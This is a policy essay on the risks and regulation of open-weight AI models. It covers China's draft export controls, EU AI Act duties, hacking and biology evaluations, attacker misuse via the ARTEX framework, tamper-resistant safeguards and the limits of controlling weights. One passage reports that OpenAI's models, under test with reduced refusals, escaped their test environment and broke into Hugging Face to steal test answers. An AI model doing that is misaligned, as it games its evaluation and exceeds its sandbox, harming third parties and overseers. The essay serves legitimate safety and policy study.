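An automatic licence is supposed to be a formality. The ministry described the procedure as 即报即出, roughly "file and export". Normally, a company must have provincial officials review a restricted technology before it signs a contract, and then apply for the licence. That process would be a poor fit for an open release. However, Shivam (2026) reports in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* that Alex Colville of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute said it was unclear what the fast procedure would mean in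 practice. Colville also warned that the rules could delay or prevent deals in which foreign cloud companies host the most capable Chinese models.

Automatic licences would be available only for restricted technologies, not prohibited ones. The prohibited list includes AI that generates malicious code, evades detection and can attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. This entry may be the most important part of the draft for open weights, because if officials decided that it covered a general-purpose model with strong hacking skills, the developer could not lawfully publish the weights. The ministries set technical thresholds for the entry, but it is unclear how they would apply them to a model that can also write ordinary software.

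### After the consultation

Public comments closed on 15 November, and no final catalogue is known to have followed by early December. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), posted on 3 December, still called the changes a proposal. The lawyers may have written it before comments closed, so it is only weak evidence that the catalogue was not yet final.

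One part of the announcement took effect immediately. Since 16 October, companies have had to register with the Ministry of Commerce before exporting any technology on the draft list, and must judge for themselves whether theirs is on it. ChinaTalk found no precedent for this in earlier revisions of the catalogue and thinks the government is gathering information before it decides what to license.

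Registration has not stopped releases. On 22 October a social media account run by the state broadcaster announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then completed open-source releases and overseas licensing, according to IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*. The account also told AI companies that they could carry on with business "as usual", as translated in Stan's *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (2026). A state outlet has reason to reassure companies, but Moonshot and Tencent did publish large models in November. In The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), the columnist Catherine Thorbecke concluded that Beijing was leaving the supply open while making clear that it could close it, which counts against the view that open release is inevitable.

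Chinese developers have changed what they publish. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that by mid-November, Tencent had reduced the hacking abilities of Hy4 before release and Moonshot had done something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Alibaba unveiled its newest flagship Qwen without weights. Ding and Anderson link these decisions to the proposed export ban, but Alibaba had already kept a top model closed in the spring, apparently for commercial reasons.

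### The EU's exemption for open models

The EU's AI Act regulates "general-purpose AI models", a category that includes all the language models discussed here. It applies to any company that places such a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. The Act's preamble lists direct download as one way of doing so, so Moonshot has duties under the Act if it offers K3's weights to Europeans, even for free.

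Article 53 gives the provider of a general-purpose model four main duties. It must:

- keep technical documentation for the authorities;
- give information to companies that build products on the model;
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a summary of the content used in training.

Free and open-source models are exempt from the first two requirements. Their providers, if based outside the EU, also don't have to appoint a representative there. The copyright policy and the training summary remain compulsory because, according to the preamble, publishing a model doesn't necessarily reveal what data went into it.

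To qualify as open source under the EU's AI Act, a developer must publish the model's weights and information about its architecture and use, under a licence that lets people use, change and redistribute the model. In guidelines published in July 2025, the European Commission excluded licences that prohibit commercial use or impose special terms on companies with many users. Many open-weight models do not meet these conditions. Developers can keep their training data secret, however, so the Act defines "open source" more loosely than the Open Source Initiative does.

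The exemption ends when a model poses "systemic risk", meaning it is capable enough that its effects on health, safety, security or society could spread across the EU. The exemption makes some sense for ordinary models because outsiders can learn a good deal by examining published weights, but a permissive licence doesn't make a dangerous model safer.

Article 51 presumes that a model has the capabilities in question if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the figure in the Chinese draft. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. The provider can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold on other grounds, such as its number of parameters, test results or how many businesses use it.

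Under Article 55, the provider of such a model must test it (including by trying to make it misbehave), assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Protection against theft does little for weights that anyone can download. According to the preamble, early notice is especially valuable for models that a developer plans to publish, because compliance may be harder to secure afterwards. The Act requires the provider to give notice, but not to get approval before it releases the weights.

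People who modify a model rarely take on these duties. Under the 2025 guidelines, someone who fine-tunes a model generally becomes a provider only if the fine-tuning takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original, and removing a model's refusals takes far less.

### What the Commission can do, and what withdrawal means

Providers have had these duties since August 2025, but the Commission has been able to enforce them only since 2 August 2026. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission can demand documents and evaluate a model to check compliance or investigate systemic risk. It needs access from the provider to evaluate a closed model, but it can download an open one.

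The Commission can then request under Article 93 that a provider comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can fine a provider that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Act defines withdrawal and recall for AI systems, meaning finished products, but the definitions are still a guide to what the terms involve. Withdrawal means preventing a product in the supply chain from reaching the market. Recall means trying to get a product back from those who already have it, or to disable it. The provider of a closed model can do both by switching off access in Europe.

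The publisher of an open-weight model can take down its files, stop its service, and ask Hugging Face and cloud companies to remove their copies. This would probably deter businesses worried about their legal position, but copies people had already saved would remain. The Commission's strongest power, when applied to open weights, therefore affects only future distribution. Webster expects any Chinese attempt to withdraw published weights to have no practical effect, also because saved copies would remain, though companies might take the files down to comply formally.

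### Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-27B under both sets of rules

K3 has more than two trillion parameters and a fairly restrictive licence, while Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B has 27 billion parameters and the permissive Apache licence. Both are already public, so the Chinese draft exempts them. The comparison below treats each model as if its developer were about to publish it for the first time under the proposed rules.

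Their training compute has to be estimated, commonly with the rule of thumb C ≈ 6ND, where C is the number of operations, N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token, and D is the number of tokens in the training data. The six comes from about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and four to work out how the parameters should change.

If Qwen uses all 27 billion parameters for every token and Alibaba trained it on 36 trillion tokens, the figure Alibaba gave for Qwen3 in 2025, then C is about 6 × (27×10^9) × (36×10^12), or 5.8×10^24. The model would exceed the EU threshold only with about 62 trillion tokens, or with a lot of additional computing outside the main training run, which also counts.

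It is harder to tell whether K3 exceeds the EU threshold. Its predecessor K2 used about 3.2% of its parameters for each token and trained on 15.5 trillion tokens. If K3 uses the same share of two trillion parameters, N is 64 billion. With as much training data as K2, C would be about 6×10^24, below the threshold. With 30 trillion tokens, C would be about 1.2×10^25, just above it. Epoch's figure for the largest Chinese models suggests a ceiling of roughly 2×10^25.

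| Test | Kimi K3 | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute (estimate) | 0.6–2×10^25 | about 0.6×10^25 |
| China: at least 10^26 operations | No (estimate) | No (estimate) |
| China: at least two trillion parameters | Yes | No |
| China: top ten in some ranking | Probably, at its launch | Possibly, on a narrow measure |
| **Result under the Chinese draft** | Licence needed, probably automatic | No licence needed on size or compute; depends on rankings |
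| EU: free and open-source licence | Doubtful | Yes |
| EU: more than 10^25 operations | Uncertain (estimate) | Probably not (estimate) |
| **Result under the AI Act** | Full systemic-risk duties if over the threshold or designated; otherwise the ordinary duties, probably without the exemption | Copyright policy and training summary only |

Both sets of rules would treat K3 more strictly, but their requirements would differ. Moonshot would need the Chinese licence before release, though getting it might involve little more than filling in a form. This part of the draft contains no safety test, but K3 would also have to comply with the prohibition on tools for cyberattacks. The European duties could involve far more work, including testing for dangerous abilities, but Moonshot could publish the weights without waiting for the Commission's decision.

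## How much danger do published weights add?

The Chinese and European thresholds depend on how large or capable a model is, but even a very capable model adds little danger if criminals can already get one just as good. Researchers use the term marginal risk for the harm a release adds beyond what existing models and other tools already make possible. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, traces the idea to a 2024 paper by Sayash Kapoor and colleagues and describes it as central to many risk analyses since. As a formula:

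marginal risk = R(with the release) − R(without it)

where R is the expected harm. The second term is the baseline, and much of the disagreement about open weights comes from people putting different things there.

For example, two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3 shortly before Moonshot was due to publish the weights. In one test, The Last Ones, a model attacks a simulated company network of about 20 computers. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). The table compares this with three baselines.

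| Baseline | Result without K3 | What K3 adds |
|---|---|---|
| Best earlier open-weight model (GLM-5.2) | Step 11 on average | Six more steps on average, and one complete attack in ten attempts |
| Best closed models, safeguards off | Step 28.5 on average | No extra skill |
| No AI | About 20 hours of an expert's work | An automated attack that usually gets about halfway and occasionally succeeds |

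The testers switched off the closed models' outer safeguards to measure the models' full ability, but the public gets them with the safeguards on. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. For a criminal who can't get past the safeguards on closed models, K3 therefore adds more than the table suggests. A foreign intelligence service with its own hackers and tools might gain very little. Zhang proposes that developers describe the attacker they have in mind before testing, using six attributes that include technical skill, money and time.

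The baseline for judging added risk also moves with each release. Bengio and colleagues warn that small increases can add up to a large one even if each release looks acceptable. If every new open-weight model raised the risk by 5% over the one before, then after twenty releases the risk would be about 2.7 times its starting level (1.05^20).

A closed baseline can move even faster. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) describes a harder simulated network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. With their safeguards off, the two Astra models broke into it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's best public model in the summer, never did. An open-weight model that got halfway would be much less capable than the Astra models, but it might be far more capable than any earlier open-weight model.

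*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) would nevertheless base scrutiny on how an open model compares with the best closed models, with the heaviest testing for open models that surpass them and only light measures for those well below. An open model would therefore need less testing as closed models improved, even if its own abilities hadn't changed. This makes sense if attackers can use the closed models, but much less if safeguards prevent that. The framework also notes that most evaluations still don't compare models systematically with any baseline.

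### Hacking tests

Hacking is easier to measure than most dangers because testers can check whether an attack on a simulated target worked. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports two kinds of test. The first is a set of 70 short tasks, ranging from ones a data analyst might manage to ones that need more than ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model at hacking when AISI ran the tests, did about as well on these as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, two closed models released four months earlier. The second kind is a long attack, such as The Last Ones, where GLM-5.2 only matched Opus 4.5, which is nearly seven months older.

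AISI puts less weight on the long attacks because it has fewer of them. It is also hard to tell whether a model gets stuck because it lacks the hacking skill for the next step or because it loses track of a long plan.

The open models were cheaper to run. At advertised prices, an attempt at a long attack cost about $85 with either version of Opus, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though V4-Pro didn't get as far. Price matters because an attacker can try more than once. If K3 completes The Last Ones one time in ten, and each attempt is independent, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. But one in ten is a very rough estimate, and an early failure on a real network might alert someone, whereas the simulated network has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

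Writing a working exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) is harder for open models. Carnegie Mellon University's ExploitBench gives a model 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and scores how powerful an attack it can build from each. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), GLM-5.2 scored 21%, compared with 41% for GPT-5.5 and 57% for Mythos Preview, an earlier restricted Anthropic model. K3 scored 32% in the joint assessment. K3 never managed to run code of its choice on the target, whereas the best closed models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

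CAISI also found that GLM-5.2 refused most of a set of 30 openly malicious requests, but none of ten exploit-writing tasks that came without a stated bad purpose. The safety group SaferAI found that the model refused none of its offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. The two findings are compatible if GLM-5.2's refusals depend mainly on how malicious a request sounds.

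Because anyone with the weights can remove these refusals, CAISI treats its figures as a lower bound on how easily people can misuse the model. Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel note in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that Hugging Face hosts thousands of versions of advanced models with their safeguards removed, including hundreds based on gpt-oss.

Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that in August Z.ai delayed the weights of its next version, GLM-5.3, by two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. The delay gave Z.ai time to test and strengthen the model's safeguards, but any safeguards it added to the weights would be as easy to remove as the old ones.

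### Misuse in 2026

The clearest evidence of harm involves ARTEX, an open-source program that directs AI agents to break into networks and runs on whichever model the user chooses. The FBI warned on 13 November that attackers had used ARTEX around the world since at least August, sometimes gaining privileged access in under three hours. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* (2026), the FBI analysed copies of ARTEX that attackers controlled and found that they mostly used Chinese models. DeepSeek's Flash models dominated because they were capable, cheap and showed few signs of guardrails.

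The victims included South Korean financial institutions, from which attackers took personal data on about 67,000 people. Reports differ on the damage from another attack, on customers of the software company ConnectWise. Infosecurity Magazine reports access to more than 2,250 customer environments, but NDTV Profit's *AI-Powered Hacking Threat* (2026) describes only attempted sign-ins. iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* (2026) says that the security firm Huntress identified at least 162 compromised environments. It also reports that South Korean police arrested seven people over attacks, mostly with ARTEX, on more than 90 organisations.

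This harm is serious, and attackers did much of it with models whose weights are public, but it is much less clear that publishing the weights made the difference. ARTEX users can rent DeepSeek's models through an API, and some probably did. The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* (2026) reports that Amazon's security researchers found one group stealing access keys to AI services and using them to pay for the AI that searched for more keys. Because those services run on a provider's servers, the provider can cut off a stolen key. The attacker who hit the South Korean banks also used agents running on Claude, a closed model, according to iAfrica.

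Counting known cases probably understates the misuse of downloaded models. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Anthropic found people using Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons, then banned and reported the accounts. If those people had run an open-weight model on their own machines, its developer could not have seen what they were doing.

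Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, has argued that the world would have been more or less fine if Anthropic's Mythos Preview had leaked. When Anthropic announced the model in April, some commentators said it would be a disaster if criminals got hold of it. In Lambert's view, GLM-5.3 has comparable hacking ability, yet little had changed more than a month after Z.ai published its weights.

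A wave of critical flaws in widely used software then emerged, which some people called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) mostly stands by his view but is nervous about it, and concedes that "fine" may be too mild a word for an expensive and difficult period for the software industry. He points out that finding a flaw is only one step in an attack. Epoch AI, for example, used GLM-5.3 to build a website that could take files from the computer of anyone who visited it in Firefox, but a criminal would still have to get people to visit.

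Lambert's test may not have happened yet. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. Six to seven months before its August launch would be early 2026, before the large jump in ability that AISI saw with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April. It is also unclear how many of October's flaws people found with open-weight models rather than closed ones, or how many they found in order to fix them.

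### Biology

In biology, the best experiment so far found little effect, but it tested models that are now old. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. They then attempted tasks in a real laboratory that together resembled the work of producing a virus. About 5% of the AI group completed the core tasks, compared with about 7% of the internet group, a difference that chance could easily explain.

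The trial's baseline is internet access without AI. If AI adds little to that, publishing the weights of a similar model also adds little, at least for novices. But only nine people completed the core tasks, so the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. The AI group did slightly better on four of the five individual tasks. When the researchers pooled the results, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a slight hindrance) to 2.62.

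The result is weaker evidence about current models. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 roughly equal in overall ability to GPT-5.2, a closed model from December 2025, so by June 2026 people could download a newer and probably better model than the novices used. Better models should help if the novices failed because the advice was poor, but may not help much if they failed because they lacked hands-on practice. The trial also can't show what AI adds for a trained biologist, who already has the practical skills and may need help with something else.

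Other tests measure models' compliance or knowledge rather than success in a laboratory. GLM-5.2 answered CAISI's sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than American models, though less often than other Chinese models. CAISI graded compliance and detail but not accuracy, so a wrong answer would score as high as an equally detailed correct one.

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to estimate the worst case by training the model to be good at dangerous biology and hacking tasks, since anyone with the weights could later try the same. This is a much better test for an open-weight model than checking whether the original refuses harmful requests. According to Zhang, gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's closed o3 on a test of practical know-how and troubleshooting relevant to biological risk. Other leading open-weight models, including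 DeepSeek's R1-0528 and Moonshot's Kimi K2, did about as well, and the best models were within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts.

Accounts of OpenAI's conclusion about gpt-oss differ. Petropoulos and colleagues report that OpenAI found the model no more dangerous than existing models, while Zhang reports that its release could add new biological capabilities. The accounts probably differ mostly because they compare gpt-oss with different models. OpenAI's paper, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), found that the retrained gpt-oss was weaker than o3, which OpenAI considered below its threshold for high risk. But it also found that gpt-oss might slightly increase the biological capabilities available from open-weight models.

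Petropoulos and colleagues object that OpenAI judged its own model without outside oversight and against a standard that keeps changing. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability without presenting comparable tests. Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe.

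### Do open weights help attackers or defenders more?

So far this comparison covers only what attackers gain. Defenders can use the same models, and if open weights help them enough, the marginal risk of a release could be negative.

July's open letter from Microsoft and other companies makes roughly this argument. The signatories admit that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", but argue that when attackers use advanced AI, defenders need comparable models to detect, simulate and respond to attacks. They add that closed models can be breached or fail in ways outsiders can't see, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure.

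Amodei's main counterexample is biology. In his reply on Anthropic's website, he worries that a sufficiently capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon with widely available materials. Defending against it would take years even in the best case, as with Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop and produce COVID-19 vaccines, whereas a software company can sometimes fix a flaw and send the fix to its customers within days. Bengio and colleagues cite one study suggesting that biology already favours attackers and that AI may increase their advantage.

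Even in computing, defenders don't clearly have the advantage. Zhang notes that an attacker needs only one successful exploit while defenders must guard every route, and that defenders can't fully trust unreliable AI tools inside the systems they protect. An early poll of experts suggests that AI may favour attackers in the short term. But Google's Big Sleep agent reportedly helped stop criminals from exploiting a flaw in 2025. Google kept control of that agent, so the incident is evidence that AI helps defenders, but not that they need public weights.

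The incident at Hugging Face is better evidence for the letter's argument. In July 2026 the company detected an AI agent that had broken into its systems through a malicious dataset, stolen credentials and spread through several internal clusters over a weekend. Staff wanted AI to help analyse a log of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the closed models they tried first were no use because the log was full of real attack commands and the providers' safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

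The staff then ran GLM-5.2 on Hugging Face's own machines and finished in hours what would usually take days. Running the model there also kept the stolen credentials in the log inside the company. David Sacks used the case to argue against limiting American models, saying the guardrails had "actually impaired defensive security", as Fortune (2026) reported on 20 July.

A day later OpenAI (2026) revealed that the attacker was a group of its closed models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased prototype. OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking skills with their refusals reduced. The models found a way out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face to steal the test's answers.

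Keeping the weights closed therefore didn't prevent this attack, and published weights helped the victim recover. But OpenAI itself had loosened the models' safeguards, so we can learn little from the case about how much public weights help criminals. Afterwards OpenAI could deactivate the prototype, encrypt it and limit who could study it, which it couldn't have done if the weights had been published.

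Public weights are also not the only way to equip defenders. After the attack, OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to a programme that gives approved security teams access to its models for defensive work. Such a programme doesn't help a company that hasn't applied before an attack, and companies that are admitted must still send their data to the provider. Hugging Face advised others to have a capable model ready on their own machines, but said it wasn't arguing against safeguards on hosted models.

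There is also a case for giving defenders a head start. AISI points out that as long as open models trail closed ones, security teams with access to the best closed models can look for flaws before attackers can download a similar model. But this only works if organisations fix the flaws in time, and small ones with old software may not. The FBI says ARTEX is particularly good at finding neglected systems.

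### Safeguards meant to survive release

Some researchers are trying to make weights safer to publish. A model's refusals are easy to remove because the model still has the dangerous knowledge. It might be better never to give the model that knowledge.

Developers can limit a model's dangerous knowledge by filtering its training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters after removing text relevant to biological threats. They then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on up to 300 million tokens of such text. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models with safeguards added after training, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

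The method has an important weakness, because a filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone supplies, for example through a search tool. Models of this size are also tiny compared with K3. Bengio and colleagues caution that filtering may also remove useful abilities, which would matter to vaccine researchers. Filtering is probably harder to apply to hacking, since a model that can write and repair software already knows much of what it needs to attack it.

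Filtering also requires developers to find the dangerous text among trillions of tokens, and they will miss some. To deal with this, developers can try modular training, in which they train the model so that knowledge of a dangerous subject collects in a separate set of weights, then delete those weights before release. Amodei called recent work on modular training by Anthropic and AE Studio, an AI research company, promising for open-weight models.

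In an earlier experiment, described in *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on English Wikipedia and used the technique to remove its knowledge of biology. When some of the training text was mislabelled, the technique gave a better trade-off than filtering between removing biology and keeping other knowledge. Restoring the biology took seven times as many training steps as it did after a common method of removing knowledge from a finished model. This makes an attack slower and more expensive, but still possible, and removing biology from a small model trained on Wikipedia is far easier than removing one dangerous skill from a frontier model.

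Developers have also tried to make finished models resist tampering. Bengio and colleagues report that released models, including gpt-oss, now use such techniques, but that people have disabled safeguards by retraining models and that it is difficult to test how well the defences work. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) also treats it as unknown how effective these safeguards will eventually be.

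If Tencent and Moonshot did reduce the hacking ability of their November models, attackers who download them get less help, but so do defenders. Hugging Face was able to use GLM-5.2 to analyse the break-in it suffered because the model could interpret attack code and did not refuse to discuss it.

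## Can a government stop weights from spreading?

Anyone who holds a model's weights can remove its safeguards, so a government that wants to keep a dangerous model from some people has to control who gets the weights or who has the machines to run them. It can do so at several points between the manufacture of the chips and the use of the finished model, but the number of parties it has to deal with grows along the way, from a handful of companies to anyone with an internet connection.

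| Step | Who acts | How many | What a government could order | What would escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Makers of chips, memory and chipmaking machines | One to three firms at the narrowest points | Export licences, tracking of sales | Smuggled chips, chips rented abroad, chips already sold |
| Training | AI developers | Perhaps a few dozen at the frontier | Notice or a licence for large training runs | Foreign developers, cheap fine-tuning |
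| Publication | The developer | One per model | Tests, delay or a ban on release | Foreign releases, leaks, theft |
| Hosting | Model-sharing sites, cloud companies | A few large sites, dozens of clouds | Removal of files, limits on renting out the model | Foreign sites, disguised uploads |
| Copying | Anyone with a connection | Potentially millions | Penalties for sharing | Private copies, file-sharing networks |
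| Use | Businesses, agencies, individuals | Millions | Procurement bans, liability, disclosure | Private machines, users abroad |

### Chips and training

Chips are the easiest part of the AI supply chain to control. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the finest patterns on advanced chips, and fewer than 20 factories produce chips for AI, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of that supply chain, measures concentration with a standard index that squares each firm's percentage share of a market and adds the results, so a monopoly scores 10,000. The fast memory that sits beside an AI chip, which only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make, scores 4,174. Cloud computing is less concentrated, at 1,410, although the top three companies hold 63% of the market.

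Officials can count chips, inspect them and stop them at a border, but some still get through. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an American case against a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. At $30,000 each, that is about 5,300 chips, far too few to train a leading model from scratch but plenty to run one. Chip controls therefore limit who can train a frontier model more than who can use one.

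The controls' effect on training isn't certain either. In July 2026, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, alleged that Moonshot had relied on restricted Nvidia servers in Thailand to build Kimi K3 (Stout, 2026, *Open Models, Closed Minds*). If that is true, the controls made K3 harder to build but didn't prevent it.

A developer would find it hard to hide training a frontier model from the government of the country where the data centre is. That government could require notice or a licence for any training run above a certain size. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that monitoring data centres may be enough to enforce domestic rules. For a treaty between rivals, it favours tracking chips, since a country might build secret data centres or spread training over several sites.

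Which models a rule like this covers depends on its threshold. Moonshot AI's K3 uses 104 billion parameters per token, according to its model card, *Kimi K3*. At the usual six operations per parameter per token, training would pass the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations after about 16 trillion tokens. Moonshot used nearly that many for the much smaller K2, so K3 very probably exceeds the EU threshold. It would have needed about 160 trillion tokens to reach the threshold of 10^26 in China's draft.

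A threshold of this size does not affect people who modify a finished model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) cites researchers who undid the safety training of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with less than $200 of computing.

### The decision to publish

A single company decides whether to publish a model's weights, and it often announces the date in advance. Before the release, when there may be only a few copies of the weights, a government with authority over the developer can forbid publication, attach conditions or ask for a delay. Beijing could have stopped K3 in the eleven days before its weights came out, while Washington could only threaten consequences. In *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, Uren (2026) doubts that the Chinese government will stay comfortable for long with releases whose safeguards are so easy to remove.

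An order to withhold weights also requires the developer to keep them secure. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first Llama model only to approved researchers. Within about a week someone posted the files as a torrent, a download that users pass among themselves without a central server. Handing weights to a large group of outsiders is therefore a big step towards publishing them, even if each person promises not to share.

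Once a model's weights are published, the number of copies grows quickly. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b gets more than three million downloads a month from Hugging Face alone, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. Many of these are probably repeat downloads by automated systems. But even if only one in a thousand left a lasting new copy, that would add more than 3,000 copies a month.

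The White House seems to accept this limit. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the administration's unpublished framework for reviewing models explicitly leaves open models unrestricted after their release. Officials had reportedly also exempted open models from review before release, so the framework may not affect them at all.

### Hosting and copying

A government can still act on the places where most people find and run a published model. Willison (2026) noted in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* that seven companies were already offering K3 through OpenRouter on the day Moonshot released the model's weights. Regulators could quickly contact all seven.

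American officials have considered several measures of this kind. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reports that one was an executive order that would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for a breach. The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, citing the New York Times, reports that another was a ban on American cloud companies doing business with the developers. The administration adopted neither.

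The effect of a ban on doing business with a developer depends partly on the model's licence. A cloud company can run a model under the MIT licence without dealing with the developer. Stout points out that putting a developer on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's export blacklist, restricts what Americans may send to it but doesn't stop them from downloading its published models. K3's licence, by contrast, requires companies that sell access to models and have revenue above $20 million over twelve months to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially. If sanctions prohibited that agreement, large American hosts would have to drop K3 or breach its licence.

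The best test so far of removing published weights involves much smaller files. In May 2025 Civitai, a site for sharing image models, banned models that reproduce the likeness of real people, after pressure from its payment processors. People had used many of these models to make sexual images without the subjects' consent. Civitai deleted at least 50,000 of the banned models. According to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*, users organised to save the models and re-uploaded more than 5,000 to Hugging Face under bland names such as "Test model". People could use a separate website to identify each file.

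About a tenth of the deleted models therefore reappeared on one site, and there may be more elsewhere. But Civitai cut off access to many models earlier than the archivists expected, and one archivist complained that "many thousands" could no longer be saved, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*. Quick removal worked best on obscure models that few people had copied. A famous model like K3 would be much harder to remove, because people all over the world had been waiting for the files.

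Hosts can recognise an exact copy by its hash, a short code computed from a file's contents, but changing a single weight changes the hash. Developers can also build a hidden identifying signal, or fingerprint, into the weights so that others can trace modified versions. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* warns that such signals are harder to maintain in open models than in closed ones. Even a durable fingerprint would help only with copies that investigators can find.

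### What the size of Kimi K3 does to enforcement

K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Moonshot stores most of them at four bits, or half a byte, each. The files should therefore take up about

(2.8×10^12 × 4) ÷ 8 = 1.4×10^12 bytes, or 1.4 terabytes.

The published files are somewhat larger, at 1.56 terabytes. More than half of the difference comes from the number format, which adds an eight-bit scaling factor for every block of 32 weights. That raises the average to 4.25 bits per weight and the total to about 1.49 terabytes. The rest probably comes from parts of the model that Moonshot stores at higher precision.

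Size is little obstacle to copying K3. The files take about three and a half hours to download at one gigabit per second, the speed of a fast home connection, and they fit on a two-terabyte portable drive.

Running K3 is much harder, because the weights have to fit in the fast memory of AI chips. Nvidia's H200, a common data-centre accelerator, has 141 gigabytes. At that size, 1.4 terabytes would fill just under ten chips, and the published files need twelve. Running the model also takes memory for the text it is processing. vLLM's *Kimi-K3* (2026), a guide for users of a popular program for running models, puts the minimum memory at about 1,680 gigabytes and recommends two linked servers with eight H200s each. Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators for a commercial service, according to the cloud company Northflank.

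Users discussing K3 on Hugging Face estimated that enough new H100s (an older Nvidia chip) to run the model would cost $550,000 to $660,000. One proposed linking 16 small desktop machines for about $100,000, though nobody in the discussion had run K3 that way. A criminal group could afford either. Renting 16 chips would be cheaper, at $48 an hour if each chip costs an assumed $3 an hour, but the cloud company might ask who the customer was.

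A model with 20 billion parameters makes a useful comparison.

| | Kimi K3 | 20-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Size at four bits per parameter | 1.4 terabytes (1.56 as published) | About 10 gigabytes |
| Download at one gigabit per second | About 3.5 hours | About 80 seconds |
| Hardware to run it | At least twelve 141-gigabyte accelerators | A good laptop |

Most people who want to use K3 have to rent access from a company, and a government can find and regulate those companies. Someone running a 20-billion-parameter model on a laptop doesn't need a host, a cloud account or even an internet connection. A rule on hosting can therefore greatly reduce the use of K3 but have almost no effect on the use of the smaller model.

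This advantage of size may not last. Someone has already republished K3 at about 2.5 bits per weight, as *Kimi-K3-Cubic-2.5Bit*. This shrinks the weights to roughly 875 gigabytes, which fit on seven H200s, probably with some loss of quality. Developers can also train a smaller model to do what a larger one did. Stanford University's 2025 AI Index reported that in 2022 the smallest model to score above 60% on a broad multiple-choice exam had 540 billion parameters, but by 2024 a model with 3.8 billion had passed that mark. That is a reduction of about 140 times, and the same reduction would take a model of K3's size to about 20 billion parameters.

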